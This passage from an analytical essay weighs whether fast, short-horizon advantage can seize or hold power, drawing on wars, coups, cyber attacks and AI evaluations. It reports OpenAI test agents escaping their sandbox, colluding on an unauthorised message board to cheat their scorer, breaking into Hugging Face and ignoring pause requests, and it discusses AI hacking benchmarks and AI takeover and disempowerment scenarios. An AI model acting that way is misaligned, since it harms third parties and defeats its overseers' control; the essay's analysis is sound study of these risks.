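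The cases suggest that quick campaigns succeed when the defender cannot or will not regroup. France had no reserve, and its government then preferred an armistice. Egypt's army lost its air cover and fled, and Syria's saw little point in fighting. Ukraine and the Soviet Union had space, fresh troops and governments that refused to give in.

The condition that the defender can't recover in time risks being circular, because every army that loses quickly meets it by definition. It is useful only if it can be judged before the war starts. Reserves, depth and allies are reasonably easy to assess in advance, but willingness to fight isn't. Many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days in 2022, and hardly anyone expected Assad to fall in 2024. A group that could tell which armies would collapse might win quickly without fighting any better than others, though it would still need an army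 ready to attack.

### What a quick victory wins

In *The Allure of Battle* (2017), the historian Cathal Nolan argues that attrition, not brilliant campaigning, settles most major wars, and that faith in the decisive battle has repeatedly led countries into wars they couldn't finish. Germany's victory in 1940 fits his argument. So does the American advance to Baghdad in 2003, which took three weeks and was followed by years of fighting.

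Nolan is writing about major wars, so his view can be true even though the median war lasts four months. Weisiger finds that only 10% of interstate wars were both long and intense, but that they caused 86% of all battle deaths. The 1866 war between Prussia and Austria is a problem for Nolan, because both were great powers and a single battle, at Königgrätz, more or less settled it. But Prussia then asked for fairly little. It took over the leadership of Germany and left the Austrian emperor on his throne with most of his lands.

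Weisiger's theory helps explain why that mattered. If two countries fight because they disagree about who is stronger, they soon learn the answer in battle and can make a deal. If one side believes the other will break any agreement, losing a battle gives it much less reason to stop. Wars in which one side insists on replacing the enemy's government tend to be of the second kind, so an attacker who wants to take power, unlike one who wants a province, gives the defenders a strong reason to fight on. Military endings also seem less durable than negotiated ones. Abroad Review's *How do wars end* covers 72 endings of fighting between states since 1946. Fighting resumed within ten years after 33% of the military endings and 15% of the diplomatic ones. The military group includes conflicts that merely petered out, though, so the 33% doesn't measure how long victories last.

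The political scientist Dan Altman has studied deliberately small seizures. In a *fait accompli*, an attacker takes something before the owner can respond, then relies on the owner to decide that getting it back isn't worth a war. Altman examined 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, seizing a small area while trying to avoid a war has become the main form of conquest. This pattern is probably the best evidence that taking something quickly can be enough. But most of these cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration, as War on the Rocks points out.

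Large conquests have become less common since 1945 while small seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center. A government that loses a small piece of territory can let it go because it still has nearly everything else, but one that loses its whole country has nothing left to protect by keeping the peace. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in August 1990. The Kuwaiti army had no chance to regroup inside the country, but the emir escaped to Saudi Arabia, where a US-led coalition spent months gathering an army before driving the Iraqis out in February 1991.

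## Can a fast cyber intrusion transfer power?

An intruder in a computer network can get from one machine to the next in seconds, while an army can move only as fast as its trucks, however quickly its commanders decide. If a few minutes of superiority is enough to win power anywhere, it should be enough in network intrusion, which AI systems have recently become very good at.

People use the word "hack" for at least four different achievements. Imagine a group that attacks a country's finance ministry:

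1. It *gets in* when it gains access to one clerk's computer.
2. It *spreads* from there to the servers that handle pensions.
3. It *causes an effect* when it stops the month's payments.
4. It *gains lasting control* if officials, banks and police start to carry out its instructions and keep doing so.

A cyber intrusion that stops a ministry from paying pensions causes serious trouble, but the ministry's staff still know who the minister is. The old British test for recognising a government also required lasting obedience. Most figures on the speed of hacking measure how quickly intruders get in and spread, not how quickly they could get people to obey them.

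### Minutes to spread, days to be noticed

The best-known figures come from companies that sell protection against intruders. They have a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but they also see more intrusions than almost anyone else. One of them, CrowdStrike (2026), measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their first move onto another machine. Among criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one case, intruders began copying data out within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

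Like the success rates of coups, this average leaves out attempts that ended early, because intruders who never got past the first machine have no breakout time. So it can't be used to predict how a typical attempt will go.

Some criminals specialise in breaking into systems and then pass their access to another group. Google-owned Mandiant found that the median delay before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports. Mandiant links the quick hand-offs to groups that now work together directly instead of selling access on underground markets. A hand-off can happen that quickly only if the second group is ready to receive it, so much of this speed comes from arrangements that the criminals made beforehand.

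Intruders often stay in a network much longer than they need to spread through it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time before discovery rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, largely because of long-term spying and North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT workers. The true figure is probably higher, because the median leaves out intrusions that were never discovered.

### AI systems on practice networks

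The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking skill on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Each model gets ten attempts.

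| Reported in 2026 | Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| August | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| August | The most capable model tested | 7 of 10 |

The April figures come from AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, and the August figures come from its American counterpart, CAISI (2026). Kimi K3 did worst of the models that finished, but its Chinese developer planned to let anyone download it. A group would then be able to use it for an attack without the developer's permission.

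The range is fairly easy in some respects. The models start with access to the network, its designers deliberately left a route through it, and nobody is defending it. Setting off alarms has no consequences for a model.

AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, with much stronger security and no planted route. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had beaten the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

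Fifteen hours is much longer than a criminal's 29 minutes, but the model had to find its own way through a network that its designers had tried to make secure. Fifteen hours is also short enough to matter in a contest like the Soviet coup attempt, which lasted three days.

The test was still easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than intended. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre said the results didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of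 Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

There is a little evidence that AI systems are improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category. In a separate set of 22 challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. Only some of those 22 tested evasion, so the comparison could easily be misleading.

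### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of very difficult tasks, some of which may have had no known solution. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face.

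Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of about 160 an hour. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that the agents entered Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July and that the company cut them off on 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

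Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack well before OpenAI did. Its monitoring, which relies partly on AI, picked up the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By the time OpenAI began shutting the agents down, they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how much this mattered.

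The agents gained little. They read five customer datasets connected with the test and obtained some credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with the company's public models and datasets. Their test scores didn't improve either. Most already had the right answers but wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject them. They also got in one another's way, and one complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

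The attack supports the idea that skill over hours can achieve a lot without a long-range plan. The agents set up a message board on 8 July and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers three days later, mostly by using each new piece of access to find the next. They had a head start, because agents in training had been discovering similar tricks since May.

But the agents never turned their control over machines into control over people. Hugging Face closed the gaps, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and none of its staff took orders from the agents. The agents did sometimes follow instructions from one another.

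### The work behind larger effects

Attackers have usually needed far more time to cause effects outside computers. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, was discovered in 2010, but researchers at the security company Symantec traced its origins to about 2005. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that only a state with great resources could have managed such an attack, and that it did limited harm to Iran's enrichment programme. The Cato Institute notes that American cyber operations also failed to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

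In December 2015, intruders who had been inside power companies' networks for at least six months cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within six hours. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In April 2022, Ukrainian officials said they had stopped a third attack before it cut off power. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for all three.

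Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat was much better timed. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine began, it disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A senior Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had mainly relied on other links. President Zelensky's videos still reached the whole country. Any advantage the attack gave Russia wasn't enough to save the advance on Kyiv.

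Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that the United States says works for the Chinese state, which China denies. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the group had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt services such as power, water and transport in a future crisis. Intruders can gain this kind of access without knowing when they will need it, much as a plotter can gain a position inside an army. But an intruder who shuts down a power station reveals that somebody is in the network, and the operators can start to remove them, whereas an officer who gives one illegal order may still command his regiment afterwards.

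None of these attackers took over a government, but none was trying to, so the cases are better evidence about physical effects than about transfers of power. Those effects took months or years to prepare in Iran and Ukraine, and the victims often repaired the damage quickly. The cases also date from before AI systems could do much of the work of an attack.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers a general explanation for why cyber operations so often disappoint. He treats them as a form of subversion, like the use of spies, because attackers secretly turn a victim's own systems against it. Attackers want speed, *intensity* (a large effect) and *control* (only the intended effect). He argues that they can't have all three, because improving one tends to make the others worse.

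The trade-offs come from the need for secrecy. Attackers need time to learn how an unfamiliar system works and find its weaknesses, as Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare. If they hurry, they understand the system less well and are more likely to expose themselves or cause effects they didn't intend. A larger effect usually requires access to more systems, or to better-guarded ones, which takes longer and gives defenders more chances to notice the intrusion. Once defenders notice, they can cancel stolen passwords, fix the weakness and remove the malware.

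The 2017 NotPetya malware, which Western governments also blame on Russia, had intense effects, but its operators had little control over them. It spread from Ukrainian companies to firms around the world, including some in Russia, and caused perhaps $10 billion of damage. Maschmeyer studied five major Russian operations against Ukraine and expects the strategic value of such attacks to be modest, according to Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*. Maschmeyer (2022) adds that such attacks tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, and few goals are more important or urgent than seizing a state.

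Jason Healey (2022) objected that this low estimate of their usefulness ignored several key factors. An attacker can also get better at everything while still facing a trade-off. A champion runner still has to choose between speed and distance, but can run both faster and further than most people. Some of the delay may have little to do with technology. An article in War on the Rocks argues that operations at US Cyber Command take weeks or months when they could take hours, because the organisation inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency.

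AI could loosen the trade-off between speed and secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders have a 1% chance each day of noticing an intruder. An attacker who needs 180 days to prepare has only a 16% chance of staying hidden throughout. If an AI system could do the same preparation in a week, its chance would be 93%. Even if working faster raised the daily risk to 10%, its chance would still be 48%, about three times the slow attacker's. The daily risk would have to reach about 23% before the slow attacker did better. A swarm as noisy as the one at Hugging Face might well reach that level, though a quieter system might not.

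Larger effects also require reliability. To silence a government at a chosen moment, an attacker might need 20 separate operations to work at once. If each independently has a 90% chance of success, all 20 will work only 12% of the time. At 99% each, all 20 will work 82% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 78%, and at that rate 20 successes in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. Real operations would also not be independent, since defenders who discovered one would start looking for the rest.

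Some of the work is hard to speed up. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the type Iran used, and an AI system that wrote the software in an afternoon would still need somewhere to test it. Control may be the hardest of the three to improve. OpenAI wanted none of what happened at Hugging Face, and agents that stray from their task and ignore one another's requests would be poorly suited to an operation that depends on exact timing.

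AI probably loosens the trilemma, mainly by shortening the time attackers need to learn a network. The results from Zero Energy are good evidence of that, at least for a small network with no security team. There is much less evidence that AI makes physical effects more reliable or easier to control.

### Has an intrusion ever changed who governs?

No known cyber intrusion seems to have been enough by itself to change who governs a country. There could be secret cases, such as someone using stolen files to blackmail a president, but nobody could count them.

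In April 2022, a criminal gang of hackers called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other agencies. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on his first day in office. Conti demanded millions of dollars and said it was determined to overthrow the government by cyberattack. The government refused to pay, and customs officers went back to paper. Chaves stayed in office, and Conti broke up within weeks. The threat was probably bluster, but Conti did seriously disrupt the government, and it still gained no authority over the people who ran the country.

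The 2016 American presidential election is a harder case. Russian military intelligence stole emails from Democratic Party officials and arranged to have them published before the vote. Donald Trump's victory depended on three states that he won by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so the leaks may have changed the result, although nobody can establish that they did. Even if they did, Trump took office because voters and officials accepted the election result, and the intruders didn't get to govern.

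An intrusion may also have helped American forces seize Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the city's lights. But removing Maduro took aircraft and soldiers, and his own vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, succeeded him.

A cyber intruder can disrupt a government much more easily than gain lasting control of it, because people have to carry out most of a government's orders. The difference would shrink in a state where software paid the soldiers and directed the weapons without anyone's agreement, since an intruder who controlled that software would be much closer to controlling the state.

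Until then, a fast intrusion looks most useful to people who are already well placed to seize power. The Turkish plotters of 2016 already had soldiers in the streets, and they might have won if they had kept President Erdogan off the air for a few hours. Cutting communications can also backfire. Egypt's government shut down the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, at the height of the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Huge crowds came out anyway, and he resigned two weeks later. Plotters who silence a whole country also lose the means of convincing distant officers that they have won.

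## Does power seized quickly last, and how often does it change hands slowly?

On 1 November 1979 Colonel Alberto Natusch overthrew the president of Bolivia. Unions went on strike, Congress refused to accept him, and he resigned after 16 days. Muammar Gaddafi took power in a coup in Libya in 1969 and ruled for almost 42 years. Both coups count as successes under a rule that requires the new leader to hold power for at least seven days.

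### How long coup leaders stay

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, Zhu compares how long leaders stay in office after a coup and after a self-coup. Leaving out anyone who lasted less than 180 days, coup leaders stayed for about 6.6 years on average. Self-coup leaders stayed for about 9.4 years after the self-coup. The number of leaders still in office at each point shows that a few very long reigns pull both averages up.

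| Years later | Leaders who came in through a coup | Self-coup leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 (40%) | 41 (68%) |
| 10 | 32 (21%) | 19 (32%) |
| 20 | 14 (9%) | 9 (15%) |

These percentages are probably a little low, because the counts also leave out leaders who were still in power when the data ended. But the 180-day rule makes coup leaders as a whole look more durable than they were, since it excludes people like Natusch.

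Self-coup leaders may owe their longer tenure to something other than the self-coup. They had already survived in office for a while and had a better idea of who would obey them. In the abstract of the chapter, Zhu reports no significant difference between the two kinds of leader after accounting for regime type and other factors, but claims in the introduction that self-coup leaders do last longer. Leaders of military regimes and personal dictatorships were more likely to lose office than leaders of regimes with a dominant party. Wealth was associated with longer tenure, and political violence with shorter tenure. Because a coup often creates a military regime, accounting for regime type could hide some of the coup's own effect.

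According to Zhu, more than half of the people who took power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also lost it irregularly.

### The danger from allies

A dictator's governing allies are the people most likely to overthrow him. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik models how a dictator and his allies share power. The dictator can use his office to gain power at their expense, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

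A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can end. Suppose the allies will attempt a coup only if it has at least a 40% chance of success, and at first it has a 60% chance. Each time the dictator quietly gives a brigade to a cousin, its chance of success falls by five percentage points. After five moves it is 35%, too low for the allies to attempt a coup. If they have a 15% chance of noticing each move in time, he has a 44% chance of completing all five unnoticed. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies' threat is still credible and "established" once it isn't.

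If that is right, leaders who survive the dangerous early years should become harder to remove. Zhu's counts fit this: about 40% of coup leaders reached five years in power, 52% of those reached ten, and 59% of those who reached ten reached 15. But these rates may rise only because the weakest leaders drop out first, just as the wars that are easiest to end tend to end first.

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), names Saddam Hussein as a dictator who achieved this sort of personal control. About two thirds of the dictators in his data from 1946 to 2008 lost power unconstitutionally, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those.

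Saddam's party, the Ba'ath, offers an unusually good comparison because it took power in Iraq by coup twice. After the first coup, in February 1963, its factions quarrelled and its militia antagonised the army. That November Abdul Salam Arif, whom the party had made president, removed it from government. The party staged its second coup in July 1968 with two officers from outside the party, and this time it removed both of them within a fortnight. Saddam spent the next decade building security services to watch the army and the party. In July 1979 he became president and, within days, had dozens of senior party members arrested during a meeting.

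The Ba'athists of 1968 were much better at keeping power than those of 1963, though not obviously better at carrying out a coup. The party stayed in power for almost 35 years. Oil money helped a great deal in the 1970s, so the difference wasn't all due to skill.

### More short contests, or a longer game?

Saddam's career could support either view of how rulers keep power. He and his allies removed one of the two officers during a lunch, and the 1979 purge took a single meeting, so someone could describe his whole rule as a series of short contests.

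If a new ruler has to survive repeated challenges, short-horizon superiority would be more valuable after a seizure than during it, because the advantage compounds. Suppose the ruler faces 12 serious challenges in ten years and has a 90% chance of surviving each. The chance of surviving them all is 28%. If the ruler were good enough to have a 98% chance each time, it would be 78%.

But a ruler's chances in each contest depend on what he did before it. Saddam was able to have his colleagues arrested in one meeting because he had spent ten years making sure the guards would obey him. A ruler who wins one contest by shooting a popular general may also make the next one harder.

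Rulers also need people to believe their promises. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) review research on how autocrats share power and stress that no dictator is inherently secure, so rulers have to give something to people beyond their inner circle. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parties, parliaments and committees of notables make dictatorships more stable, partly because allies who meet the ruler regularly can check what he is doing instead of starting a coup because of a rumour.

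A ruler can set up a committee in a day, but his allies will want to see whether he keeps listening to it. Building a record of keeping promises can take years, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that time. It requires patience and consistency more than foresight, so the obstacle is different from the unpredictability that limits forecasters. An ordinary politician can build such a record, and so could a system that wasn't especially good at planning, if it behaved reliably for long enough.

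### When outsiders remove the ruler

The American-led invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, and Baghdad fell on 9 April. Only in January had the Pentagon set up the office meant to run the country afterwards. In May the occupation authority barred senior Ba'athists from public jobs and dissolved the army, which left hundreds of thousands of soldiers out of work. An insurgency grew over the summer and had become a sectarian civil war by 2006. American troops left at the end of 2011 and came back in 2014 after the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul.

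The invasion ended Saddam's rule for good. But the politicians who took over came largely from Shia and Kurdish parties that had opposed him for decades, several of them from exile, and some had closer ties to Iran than Washington liked. Better planning might have made the occupation calmer, so Iraq is stronger evidence of what happens when an invader neglects to consolidate power than it is that nobody could have done so.

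The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 took about two and a half hours. It left the existing state in place, and Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

Rodríguez was still governing Venezuela in early December. In early July, her 180-day interim mandate was about to expire and it was unclear what would follow, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth is in Venezuela to meet interim leaders* (2026) reports that the mandate expired and she remained head of state. She shares power with her brother Jorge, who presides over the National Assembly, and Diosdado Cabello, who has influence over the secret police, according to a New Yorker profile summarised in La Opinión's *Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones*. All three were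 already powerful under Maduro.

The profile also says everybody knows the Americans run the country. They certainly have a lot of influence. Rodríguez has opened the oil industry to private companies, and in August President Trump announced a deal for the United States to take control of some Venezuelan oil reserves. Yet more than 300 political prisoners were still detained in December, even though the US secretary of state had called for further releases in November, according to Boursorama's *Venezuela : la présidente annonce des grâces politiques, veut renégocier la dette extérieure* (2026).

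Elections are moving slowly too. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that on 3 December there was still no date for a presidential vote. Washington wants Venezuela to renew its supreme court first and its electoral authority soon afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. But the Assembly, which her brother leads, must approve all 32 new judges, according to The Rio Times' *Capriles Backs Machado, Faults Assembly* (2026). Rodríguez argues that only someone who knows the Venezuelan state from the inside can lead the transition, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). Her argument is self-serving, but Washington has so far acted as if it were true.

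A raid of a few hours removed Venezuela's president and gave the United States much more influence over the country. The United States has had to work through the people already in charge, because the raid didn't supply new ones whose orders Venezuelan soldiers and officials would follow. The raid may still be a worrying precedent, because an attacker that can frighten a government into cooperating has less need to replace it. The United States could make such threats because of its armed forces, which it had been using against boats near Venezuela since September 2025. Eleven months is too short to tell whether the arrangement will last.

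### Taking power a step at a time

Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, tried both a fast and a slow route to power. His coup attempt in 1992 failed within a day. He then won the 1998 presidential election, and voters approved his new constitution a year later. In 2004 his allies in parliament enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. A 2009 referendum abolished the limit on presidential terms, and he governed until he died in 2013. His opponents overthrew him in April 2002, but the businessman they installed promptly dissolved parliament and the supreme court. Support for the new government collapsed, and Chávez was back in office within two days.

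Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), uses the term "executive aggrandizement" for this kind of slow takeover by an elected leader, usually through legal channels. She argues that since the Cold War, classic coups and crude election-day fraud have become less common, while aggrandizement and subtler ways of tilting elections have become more common.

Taking power slowly makes it harder for opponents to act together, which the coordination account of coups helps explain. People who want to defend a government need a signal to act at the same moment. Tanks in the street provide one, but a law on judges' appointments doesn't, since each opponent may be alarmed by it and still doubt that enough others will protest. However, a leader who takes the slow route has to keep winning votes or keep judges loyal for years, and can lose an election before the takeover is complete.

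Figures on how democracies end support Bermeo's view. *How Democracies Fall Apart* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 2016) attributes 64% of democratic collapses between 1946 and 1999 to coups. Between 2000 and 2010, gradual takeovers by elected leaders accounted for 40%, about the same share as coups. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, 2019) finds that gradual erosion under a legal façade has become the main pattern since the mid-1990s. Zhu similarly finds that the odds of a self-coup attempt were 55% lower during the Cold War than afterwards. Of the 83 self-coup attempts between 1945 and 2023, 64 (77%) succeeded, compared with about half of coups, presumably because incumbents start in a strong position, though they can still lose, as South Korea's president did.

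Coups still happen despite these percentages. Officers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon since 2020. Studies of failed democracies leave out cases in which one dictatorship replaces another, which often happens through a coup. Slow erosion therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of all new autocracies than of democratic collapses.

Germany in 1933 partly fits both categories, the quick seizure and the slow change of power. Adolf Hitler tried a coup in Munich in November 1923, but it was over by the next day. He spent the following years building a party that won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932. On 30 January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. The parliament building burned down on the night of 27 February, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended basic rights. On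 23 March, 52 days after Hitler's appointment, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. Stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote, and the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding. The Nazis kept up the appearance of legality throughout those 52 days.

Most historians think that a Dutchman acting alone started the Reichstag fire. If so, the Nazis exploited an event they hadn't planned within hours of it happening, as someone skilled at short-term opportunism would. But they could do this because they already ran the interior ministries of Germany and Prussia, and Hermann Göring had started enrolling stormtroopers as auxiliary police several days earlier.

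The Nazis hadn't built their party on a reliable forecast either. The party grew mainly because of an economic depression that it didn't cause, and it lost votes in November 1932. Two months later, a group of conservatives who thought they could control Hitler persuaded Hindenburg to appoint him chancellor. They would have had no reason to want him without the party.

### Losing influence to AI without a seizure

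The leaders Bermeo describes intend to gain power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies to AI without any person or machine planning it.

Kulveit and colleagues start their argument with the reasons governments and economies serve people. People can vote, strike or stop buying a product. They think it may matter even more that states and companies need people to do the work. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and states depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to follow orders.

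If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that insist on using people will lose out to those that don't. States will then have less reason to care what their citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to the public because they don't need its taxes. Attempts to resist in one area could fail because of pressure from another. For example, voters might want to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could spend money to persuade both politicians and voters otherwise. In the end people might be unable to influence anything important, or even to afford food and energy.

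On this account, competition between companies and between states shifts power to AIs, even if no AI wins a contest or carries out a strategy. Asking whether an AI is better over hours or over years therefore misses the danger.

The main criticism is that this process would leave some people very powerful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the most convincing versions of the story either depend on AI systems that don't do what their owners want or end with a few humans holding power. When wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who by default are people. A few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. If their AI systems honestly warned them that they were about to lose everything, it is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost it. The author guesses that everybody losing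 power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misaligned AI.

This objection seems largely right about who would lose. In rentier states, for example, oil income has made rulers less answerable to citizens but no less powerful. But that is little comfort to everyone else, and the objection still describes a huge transfer of power with no decisive phase. The author also admits that a stronger version was more convincing than expected. In that version, many companies compete to sell flattering AI systems to people who would rather not hear bad news, so truthful warnings are available but few people want them.

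Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that these gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the people who would organise against it. Societies react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough people come to believe that AI is about to make them powerless, mass movements and serious conflict could begin long before it does.

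People would surely react, as he says, but they might not win. A general strike hurts a government much less once machines can replace its workers and soldiers, so resistance would probably have to come early. His argument also makes the slow and fast scenarios less separate, because a long loss of influence could set off a sudden struggle for power, which the side with the better machines might win in days.

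### How dramatic cases distort the picture

A list of famous seizures of power will contain far too many sudden ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power changes hands illegitimately 100 times, 40 times quickly and 60 times slowly. If writers notice 80% of the quick cases and 20% of the slow ones, they will list 32 quick cases and 12 slow ones. Almost three quarters of the list will be quick, although most of the 100 cases were slow.

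Datasets reduce this problem but don't remove it, because researchers need a date for each event they count. Chávez's 1992 coup attempt is easy to date, but it is much harder to name the day he became too powerful for an ordinary election to remove him. Scholars who disagree about the day may also disagree about whether this happened at all.

Judging coups by well-known dictators also makes quick seizures look more durable than they are, because leaders who last are more likely to become famous. Gaddafi is well known largely because he ruled for decades, while few people outside Bolivia remember Natusch. In Zhu's data, about three in five coup leaders drop out of the count within five years, even with those who fell in the first six months excluded.

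Failed attempts at slow takeover are even easier to miss. Poland's Law and Justice party spent eight years weakening the independence of the courts and turning public television into its mouthpiece, then lost its majority in the October 2023 election and left office. If the party's leaders had sent soldiers to occupy parliament and failed, lists of coups would include the attempt.

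## Are AI systems better at short horizons than at long ones?

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in machine-learning research. (An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line, and keep working on its own.) METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

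The argument about short contests assumes this pattern, and Barak and Edelman's reasoning about unpredictability gives reason to expect something like it. But nobody in the test had to keep a plan going for 32 hours. The experts' 32 hours were four separate eight-hour attempts, of which only the best counted, and the agents did best when METR divided their time into many short tries. RE-Bench shows how much each side gained from extra time on a technical problem, up to about a working day at a stretch.

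### Where people overtake agents

The models in that test are long obsolete, but people still overtake newer ones. METR (2026) looked for the point where people overtake AI systems in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% reduction takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500.

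It then let six AI models work on the same program, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is METR's term for the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, achieved no real improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster, which gives them expenditure horizons of about $2,300 and $3,300. These figures are rough and depend on how much a 1% gain costs people. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if that cost were $1,000, and $14,400 if it were $10,000.

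METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and then more time or money hardly helps, whereas people can climb for more. The competition's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, similarly thinks that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Ord points to a METR chart in which agents' results level off as spending rises, while people's keep improving.

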